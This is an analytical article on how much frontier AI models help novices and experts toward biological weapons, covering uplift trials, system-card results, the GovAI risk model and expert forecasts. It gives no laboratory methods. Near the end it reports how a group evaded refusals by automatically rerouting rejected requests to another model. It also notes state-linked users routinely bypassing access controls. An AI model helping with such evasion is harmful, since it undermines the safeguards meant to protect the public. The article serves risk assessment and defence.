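In February 2026 researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a data company that works for AI developers, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave computer-based biology tasks to beginners who could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compared them with beginners who had only the internet. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

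With AI, the beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Dividing 17% by 5% gives a risk ratio of about 3.4. The conversion formula in the previous section gives 3.6 because of rounding. The interval for the risk ratio is about 2.4 to 5.3.

The correction doesn't change the main conclusion, because tripling beginners' accuracy is a large effect, even though those with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. But a reader who mistook 4.16 for a risk ratio would expect the assisted group to get about 21% right.

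One of the tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting problems on which models had outscored experts by early 2025. It has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Each lists several statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones. Beginners scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI. Random guessing would score at most about 6%, so it is unclear whether the internet helped beginners at all.

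Virologists scored 22% on the same test without AI, lower than the assisted beginners. The beginners also beat experts on two of the three other tests that experts had taken. But some of the beginners' advantage may have come from extra time, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Models working alone often outscored beginners who used them. On two of the tests, models alone scored 49% and 61%, while assisted beginners scored 25% and 42%. Many beginners would have done better by copying a good model's answers. Instead, 83% of the participants with AI tried to check what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

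If so, people could gain more from AI by learning when to trust it, even if the models never improved. But trusting a model only helps when it is right, and a beginner usually can't tell whether it is.

On one general test of difficult questions, assisted beginners scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation between a person and a model is especially useful for open-ended problems. The difference may instead have arisen because a few participants found questions from the test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

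AI also gave no measurable advantage on the longest task, where the internet-only group scored 58% and the assisted group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on. They suspect that participants therefore didn't need AI to find the right source and only had to understand it. The result is weak evidence because the task's instructions accidentally omitted a section, but it fits the idea that much of AI's help on the other tasks came from finding and connecting information.

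The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered the written questions. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, which let the researchers compare people with themselves and remove many differences in ability. But alternating is not the same as random assignment, and ten people can't represent beginners in general. The study also tested only work done on a computer. There are two possible conflicts of interest. SecureBio built the virology test, and the lead author has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

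Models have since improved, and Hindustan Times reports that the latest ones score 55% to 61% on the virology test. Such scores are becoming less useful for estimating risk, because a test that models already pass easily can't distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology test tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still are.

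### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial of physical laboratory work in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They came to a laboratory for four hours every weekday for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with all AI tools blocked.

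Each participant attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for parts of producing a virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and try again when they failed. The earlier laboratory study mentioned at the start had only about ten participants.

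The trial closely followed the rules for a good experiment. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers. Only two coordinators knew who was in which group, and they collected and shuffled the finished samples before passing them to the scorers. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

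They did change some details later. After the trial ended, for example, they lowered the pass mark for one task because they had supplied too little material for people to reach the original mark. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either group.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

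The AI-assisted group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates for that task were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created, for instance if AI made weaker participants more likely to stay.

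The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of one core task.

This is weaker evidence than leading in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because the steps within a task come one after another. A person who gets far counts at every step along the way, so a few such people could put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI had helped people get further.

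Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single model that allowed for differences in people's skill and task difficulty. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

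A risk ratio of 1.42 gives an attributable fraction of about 30%, with a range from minus 35% to 62%. If AI never turned a success into a failure, roughly three in ten successes with it would not have happened otherwise. At the low end of the range, 135 people would have succeeded without AI for every 100 who succeeded with it. The 30% applies only to a typical task in the trial and cannot describe AI's share of a whole weapons project.

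### Why "no significant difference" is not "no help"

A statistical test measures how surprising a result would be if the tool had no effect. When few people succeed, even a useful tool may not produce a surprising result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the main outcome. If two more people in the AI group had finished the core tasks, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the headlines might have been that AI helps.

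The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

By this argument, the main outcome is consistent with moderate help, no help or some harm, so it isn't evidence that AI helped. Quoting the trial as proof that chatbots are useless to beginners overstates its result, and so does quoting the 1.42 without its range.

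The trial does provide some evidence about large effects. In a survey before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The ratio of those predictions, 2.25, is still within the trial's range, but the counts suggest that the true gain was at most about seven percentage points, not the predicted 15. The forecasters' biggest mistake was overestimating how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI.

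One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considers this baseline one of the trial's most useful results. People had disagreed widely about what beginners could do with the internet alone, and the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

The trial's conditions could have made AI look either less or more useful than it would be to a real attacker. Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a picture can help a model work out what went wrong. A determined person might learn to use the tools better. On the other hand, everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately, so the trial didn't measure how much AI would help with obtaining the equipment,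 setting up the laboratory or joining the tasks into one project.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The models in the trial had beaten experts on written tests but had only a small effect in the laboratory. A natural explanation is that participants were limited by physical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and the eighth week, participants with AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

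But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In one core task, participants first had to make choices on a computer and then carry out the work by hand. According to the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

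In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who had requested any materials, 27 used a wrong option in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method, so only 29 could have succeeded.

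| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| People who made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| People who completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the right choices | 21% | 41% |
| Expected successes if all 60 had chosen correctly | 13 | 25 |

The last row is calculated by stages, as in the previous section. By the original count, perfect advice about the choices would have added only one success, because nearly everyone already chose correctly. By the recount, it could have added about 13, doubling the number of people who finished. The manual work had seemed to be almost the only obstacle, but now making the right choices seems about equally hard.

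The figure of 25 is probably too high, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or better with their hands. Fewer than 41% of the others might have succeeded with the right advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway, and say only that the success rate could be "as high as" 41%.

Using each person's last attempt may add to the problem. Suppose someone chose correctly at first, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong option. The recount would attribute the failure to the choice, although the first failure was manual. Everyone who finished the task also counts automatically as having chosen correctly. Both effects push the 41% upwards.

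The recount also covers only people who had AI, so it can't show whether the models' advice was worse than what the others found online. Even among people who made the right choices, only 41% succeeded. Besides the manual work, bad advice was an obstacle that a better model might remove.

Rodriguez and colleagues claim that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, since the choices can be made and checked on a computer. But their evidence is about the models' answers, and the earlier trials show that beginners often fail to get results of their own even when the model is capable.

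### How long basic skills take to learn

The recount is part of a longer dispute about tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that the need for it has stopped well-funded weapons programmes and will stop most terrorists. SecureBio's scientists think people have exaggerated this obstacle. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty.

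Jia and colleagues arrange these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to biological harm requires only the foundational skills, which a beginner can learn quickly.

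To show how common these skills are, they cite about 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and 7,500 students who compete in iGEM each year. Jefferson and colleagues used iGEM to argue the opposite, because the teams relied heavily on senior scientists. Both readings are fair, since many ordinary people do learn laboratory work, but degree students and iGEM teams usually have someone to teach them, and a secret attacker might not.

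The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point because nobody taught the participants. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the belief that such work depends on years of working with a mentor. The result also supports SecureBio's view of basic skills. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even in a well-equipped laboratory, so learning individual skills does not mean a person can soon do everything a project needs.

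Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest cases also concern other stages. The Soviet team, already trained and equipped with 400 pages of documentation, failed for two years to move production to a new site. No trial has tested a task like that. Much of the know-how she describes belonged to groups whose members had learned to work together, while the trial's participants worked alone.

The two sides disagree most about what an attacker would have to do. If a crude project needs only skills that a beginner can learn in weeks, tacit knowledge gives little protection even without AI. If it needs production, adaptation and teamwork, her cases remain relevant, and the important measurement is how far AI can replace expert judgement. Models can supply some of that judgement in writing, but the laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 beginners couldn't make much use of it.

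### Developers' own trials

AI companies run trials before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has published the most results. In May 2025 it reported that plans for obtaining a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high when the people writing them had Claude Opus 4 as when they had only the internet.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group in the trial had only eight to ten people, who worked for up to two days with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. They were contractors from two recruitment companies, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, looked at seven developers in July 2025 and listed no comparable trial by the other six,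 though it did not count OpenAI's 2024 study.

A score 2.53 times as high doesn't mean an attack is 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Graders can award marks for every sensible part of a plan, but a single serious mistake can make the whole plan fail. After an earlier trial, Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A tool could double the average score without producing a workable plan, or raise it only slightly but make a plan workable by correcting its one serious mistake.

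Anthropic later tested people with more training. In a virology trial reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. This trial and the earlier one used different tasks and participants, and experts who already score well have less room to improve, so the fall from 2.53 to 1.97 does not show that newer models help less.

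In a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic tested in early 2026, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model working as an agent. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives these figures and also reports that participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but if a single critical mistake would ruin the work, most attempts would still fail.

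Anthropic also reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with the internet, apparently in a separate trial from the same system card. The difference was statistically significant, and the trial had 33 participants, more than the 2025 planning trial. But the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

Later system cards distinguish more carefully between users. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already have the expertise. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new ones. It found the same judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.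 It concluded from human trials and automated tests that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design a new weapon. These judgements draw on several kinds of evidence, so they can't be compared directly with a ratio such as 2.53.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest in all these trials because it designs them, pays for them, interprets the results and earns money from releasing the model. Small trials make the conflict worse because they usually miss moderate effects, which lets a company report that it found no significant difference. Anthropic's published results have mostly shown that its models help, and it introduced stricter safeguards for Opus 4. But outsiders still have to trust the company's choice of task, participants and pass mark.

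Industry is involved in independent trials too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gave money to Active Site and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Staff at several AI companies helped design and run the trial. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The blind scoring and the registered outcome are better protection than that assurance, because they would have made it hard for anyone to steer the result.

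### Testing newer models and experts

By November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with that year's models. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author writing for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies can give every model. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing a second model in the same trial would cost little more.

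This schedule assumes a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. A trial of an open model would have to finish before release to be of much use.

People who have never worked with AI are becoming harder to find, so researchers can instead give every participant a model and randomly assign which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small test of this design outside biology, in which people spent eight hours making a program run faster. Those with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design can show how much more one model helps than another, but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

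OpenAI and Anthropic have tested experts on written work, but no published trial has measured how much AI helps trained scientists in a laboratory. This is the most important gap in the evidence. Richard Moulange expects this group to benefit most. Experts cost more to recruit, and a trial would need a harmless task that they could not already do. If the task involved new research, the organisers would also have to decide in advance what counted as success and make sure that the work did not create a danger.

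No trial can follow a harmful project from intention to attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of particular steps.

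## Estimating by expert judgement and risk models when no trial is possible

Trials can measure how well people plan or do laboratory work, but a risk estimate also has to include how many people will attempt an attack, how often someone will stop them, and how much harm a successful attack will do. Researchers can't make a random group of people want to commit a massacre. They can test whether a company notices a suspicious order, but not whether the police would notice a real plotter over months of work. They also can't release a disease to count its victims. Analysts therefore take these numbers from records of similar events and from the judgement of experts.

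### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. It starts with a precise question, which many surveys lack. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. One expert who agreed might have meant a 5% increase and another a fiftyfold one. A better question specifies the event, the period and the amount of harm, for example "What is the probability that people will cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028?"

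The experts first answer alone, because in a meeting the most senior or confident person can sway the rest. The organiser then circulates the answers and the reasons for them, and everyone can revise, since one expert may know about a failed plot that the others have never heard of. The organiser usually takes the median of the final answers, because a single extreme answer can distort an average. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 50%, the median is 0.2% but the average is about 10%.

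Each expert should also give a range, such as one with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The organiser can check an expert's ranges with questions whose answers are known, and about nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain the answer. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only 10 of 20 answers is overconfident, so the organiser can widen her ranges or give her estimates less weight.

The most important forecasts are almost impossible to score this way. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% and another at 1.05%. The chance of ten years without one is about 98.5% under the first estimate and about 90% under the second. Ten such years would hardly help in choosing between the estimates, although one is seven times the other.

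### The GovAI model

Luca Righetti's 2025 model for GovAI combines such judgements into an estimate of risk. It covers attacks by one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, who make a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six numbers:

1. how many people have the relevant education and enough money;
2. what share of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
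3. what share of those could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the risk of discovery;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely a completed attack is to start an epidemic;
6. how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" in the table), and everyone else. Where a cell has two values, the second is for a scenario with more capable AI.

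| Input | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

The evidence for these numbers varies greatly in quality. The sizes of the groups come from American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world. Righetti based his estimate of deaths, about 2.5 million with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, on the long record of natural epidemics. His estimate of the chance that an attack starts an epidemic relies much more on private conversations with experts. He broke that chance into three probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%, and rounded it to 20%.

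Experts disagreed strongly about how likely people were to succeed in the laboratory. Some whom Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had put the chance of success at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals and at most 5% for novices. In a larger survey, the median answers implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates.

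Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past plots and the survey that, of attackers who spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months, a sixth for six months and a twelfth for a year. The survey answers implied that nearly two thirds of the successes among science graduates would come from people who worked for at least a year. A tool that helped only these people would reach few attackers, so a tool would have to help within the first three to six months to raise the overall success rate much.

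In the AI scenario, AI has passed two tests. A trial has found that it enables ten more in every 100 science graduates to make a virus within three months. A panel of judges has rated attack plans that graduates wrote with AI at an average of 7 out of 9. The scenario includes no new safeguards, because Righetti wanted to know how much safeguards would help.

According to GovAI, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack in the baseline, and the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario, 981,000 people could do it and the annual chance is 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase that Righetti values at about $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the annual chance would rise only to 1.3%, but estimated deaths would reach 52,000 a year.

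### More people able, and more people trying

In Righetti's model, the chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold because more people can succeed and, by assumption, more people try. Readers can separate the two effects by recalculating the model from its printed figures, but one row needs checking first.

The tables in the GovAI report mislabel the third input. It is the percentage who would succeed, but the tables call it the percentage who "would still be caught" or stopped. The report's detailed explanation uses it as a success rate, multiplying the 33,000 biologists who could succeed in the laboratory by 65% to get the 22,000 who could also do the rest. Taken literally, the label would also mean that trained biologists are far more likely to be caught than novices. A reader who followed it would calculate that AI raises the risk fifteenfold, to about 2.7% a year.

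The value for the two less expert groups also varies within the report. It is 33% in the summary, 26% in the later tables and 50% in one sentence of the explanation. Using 26% gives the results closest to the published ones.

At the baseline, the number of capable biologists is 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67, or about 20,000. The same calculation gives 52,000 capable science graduates and 52,000 other capable people. Multiplying each number by that group's rate of trying and adding the results gives 0.0081 completed attacks a year. One in five of these would start an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. The next step is to change only the numbers for ability, and then also the rates of trying.

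| | Capable people | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 124,000 | 0.16% |
| More people able to succeed | 1,132,000 | 0.69% |
| More people able, and more willing to try | 1,132,000 | 1.14% |

Greater ability multiplies the risk by about 4.2, and the extra attempts multiply it by another 1.65. If the summary's 33% is used instead of 26%, the factors would be about 4.7 and 1.7. The number of capable people grows ninefold, but greater ability raises the risk only about fourfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom try. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, but only a fifth of the risk in the AI scenario.

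As with the two burglary tools, the split depends on which change is calculated first. If the rates of trying change first, they multiply the risk by only 1.26, because few science graduates can succeed yet. Greater ability then multiplies it by 5.6. Without the assumption about attempts, the annual chance would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%, so that assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase.

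A trial could show whether AI makes ten more of every 100 graduates capable, but not whether the share who try would double. Righetti assumes it would double because more people might attempt something if they knew that AI made success much more likely. That is plausible, but he has no data on the size of the effect. If the share who try rose tenfold in the two less expert groups instead of doubling, the annual chance would be about 4.7%.

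The scenario also supposes that AI helps people plan, yet the share who overcome practical obstacles stays at 26%. Righetti assumed that a drop in the average ability of those who succeed in the laboratory would roughly cancel out this help. The few graduates who can succeed there today are probably unusually capable, so they would also be good at the rest, while the many who could succeed only with AI would be more ordinary. This is a sensible way to handle correlated skills, but a reader can't tell from the unchanged 26% how large he thought either effect was.

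### Attackers who adapt

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, a computer model that combined experts' probabilities for the successive steps of an attack. The committee objected that fixed probabilities describe an attacker's choices badly, including the decision to attack. It wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, who watch a country's defences and choose what best serves their aims. It also found the model needlessly complex, and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

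The difference can be large. Suppose a burglar is equally likely to choose either of two cottages and has a 40% chance of success at each. An alarm then cuts his chance at one of them to 10%. If he keeps choosing at random, his overall chance falls to 25%. If he notices the alarm and goes to the other cottage, his chance stays at 40%, and the alarm has only moved the risk from one owner to the other.

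Righetti's model avoids the complexity by using only six inputs, which readers can change in an online version. But it accounts for attackers who respond to new opportunities only by doubling the rate of attempts. It also leaves out what those attackers would otherwise have done. Some people drawn to a biological attack by AI might have used a bomb or a gun instead, so the deaths they cause would partly replace other deaths. This hardly matters for an epidemic that kills millions, but it could matter a good deal for a crude attack that harms a few people.

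### Evidence on how many people try

Counts of past attempts to obtain or use biological weapons depend on what they include. GovAI cites a database of 130 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain such weapons, 26 of which succeeded. An earlier study of the twentieth century found only 14 cases of terrorists with an interest in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired them. Stephanie Batalis counts only attacks that were carried out, and finds fewer than a couple of dozen.

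None of these counts covers the exact event in the model, so Righetti looked for comparisons. Known plots with unconventional weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. He also thought epidemic attacks might be about as common as publicly known attempts to assassinate US presidents, which would give about 0.1 per million. Surveyed experts and forecasters gave estimates from 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates, but he suspected that some had misread the question, so he gave their answers less weight. He chose 0.03, which is between the two comparisons, but 0.01 or 0.1 would be about as easy to defend.

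Public records probably miss many attempts, because police may stop a plot early and never announce it. For one toxin, public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was more than ten a year. Attempts also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average over past decades may be a poor guide to the next few years.

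If the model's rates applied to everyone in the three groups, two or three people a year would already be spending at least a month on an epidemic weapon, and nearly all of them would fail. Rose Hadshar, Righetti's collaborator, found roughly two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, among known cases of people who pursued biological agents over about 30 years. Either most attempts stay hidden, or the model's rates are too high, or those rates fit only people with the skill to succeed.

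AI companies can see some attempts that police never record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Bettelheim and Owens count five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful in order to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats.

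The cases are weak evidence of how often people attempt biological attacks. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and writes that they "aren't typical misuse", so the count of five depends on the company's selection as well as its users' behaviour. Most of the cases also seem to involve researchers backed by institutions, while Righetti's rates concern individuals and very small groups. An attempt can also continue after a company blocks a request. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that one group used a service that automatically sent rejected requests to another AI model. If two companies each reported that group, adding up their reports would count it twice.

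Intent is the hardest part to establish. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* includes a warning that nobody knows whether the researchers meant to make weapons, although one case involved a military institution. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, still considered them real-world support for the concern that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI. Legitimate scientists ask many of the same questions, and Anthropic thinks sophisticated users exploit this to keep their purposes deniable.

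When so few people intend harm, even an excellent detection system would flag mostly innocent users. Suppose that ten in a million people who ask a chatbot about biology want to hurt someone. A system that flags nine of those ten and one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would want to hurt anyone. To estimate a rate of attempts, an analyst would need to know how many users a company examined, how many real cases its system misses, and how many flagged users turned out to be harmless.

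Governments may know more about who might attack and what those attackers can already do. Transformer reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its own understanding of this is limited, partly because official information is restricted.

### Medians, averages and false precision

The recalculation above gave 124,000 capable people at the baseline, but the model's own figure is 89,000, the median of 100,000 rounds of a Monte Carlo simulation. The two differ partly because many of the ranges are lopsided and some of the printed figures lie above the middle. For example, GovAI prints 1% for science graduates' success in the laboratory, with a range of 0.1% to 4%, but the geometric mean of that range's endpoints is about 0.6%. Rounding also contributes to the difference, as does summing the groups, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

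The model's figure is 2,000 deaths a year, but a 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths would be 3,750. The report calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", which normally means an average, but it is the median of the simulated results. The average is higher because a few very bad combinations of values raise it but barely change the median. If the results are lopsided in the way Righetti assumes for most of his inputs, their average is roughly four times the median. A government comparing this danger with floods or traffic accidents would want the average.

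Critics also object to the false precision of such models. The estimate of 1.05% looks like a measurement, but the top of its range is 85 times the bottom. Experts using similar models can reach very different conclusions. GovAI points to Matthew Bunn's and John Mueller's estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism as an example.

The usual reply is that an unstated estimate has the same faults, but nobody can see them. An official who calls the danger negligible and spends nothing on it has also judged how many people would try and how often they would succeed, using the same poor evidence. Unlike the word "negligible", a written model lets critics change individual assumptions. Someone who doubts that attempts would double can change that number and see the risk fall to 0.69%.

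This is a good defence of writing the numbers down, provided that people quote them with their ranges and assumptions. A headline that gave only the 1.05% could mislead readers more than "we don't know" would. The ranges can also mislead. As in the burglar's case, the same unknowns affect both the baseline and the AI scenario, so the risk is higher with AI whatever values those unknowns take. Readers who see only that the two ranges overlap might conclude that AI could make no difference.

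### What agreement among experts is worth

Righetti asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, to review his estimates in spring 2025. GovAI advised them to spend about five hours on it. The reviewers gave a range for every input, saw what those ranges implied, and could then depart from the model in their final answers. Righetti circulated a summary of their answers and reasons and let them revise. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year at the baseline (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the AI scenario (range 0.1% to 3.3%).

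These results are close to Righetti's own, but the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before they answered. People's answers tend to stay near a number they have just seen. Righetti acknowledges this risk, which he accepted so that the reviewers would have detailed information.

Experts can also share errors without talking to each other, because they have read the same few case studies and papers. Suppose that n equally reliable experts make errors with a correlation of r. Averaging their answers is then worth as much as averaging this many fully independent ones:

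n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the correlation between experts' errors (r) is 0.5, eleven experts give less information than two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation among biosecurity experts, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The six subject experts differed more from Righetti than the combined result suggests. Their median number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose to 981,000. Their median annual risk tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. A panel's medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's answers should be, because the median answer to each question can come from a different expert.

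### The Forecasting Research Institute's studies

A larger panel answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Nearly four in five of the experts had a doctorate. Righetti used the panel's answers as evidence for several of his inputs, so agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation.

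The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The researchers asked it first without conditions, and then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% without conditions to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written troubleshooting problems described earlier.

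The median expert on the panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep their most capable models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Oddly, the experts' median estimate rose more if AI scored high on a written test (to 1.5%) than if half of non-experts could do the work (to 1.25%). The gap is small and may be noise. Experts may also have taken the test score as a sign that AI would be good at many other things. An estimate of the risk if a condition holds also reflects whatever else would be different in that case, so it can't show how much of the extra risk the condition itself would cause.

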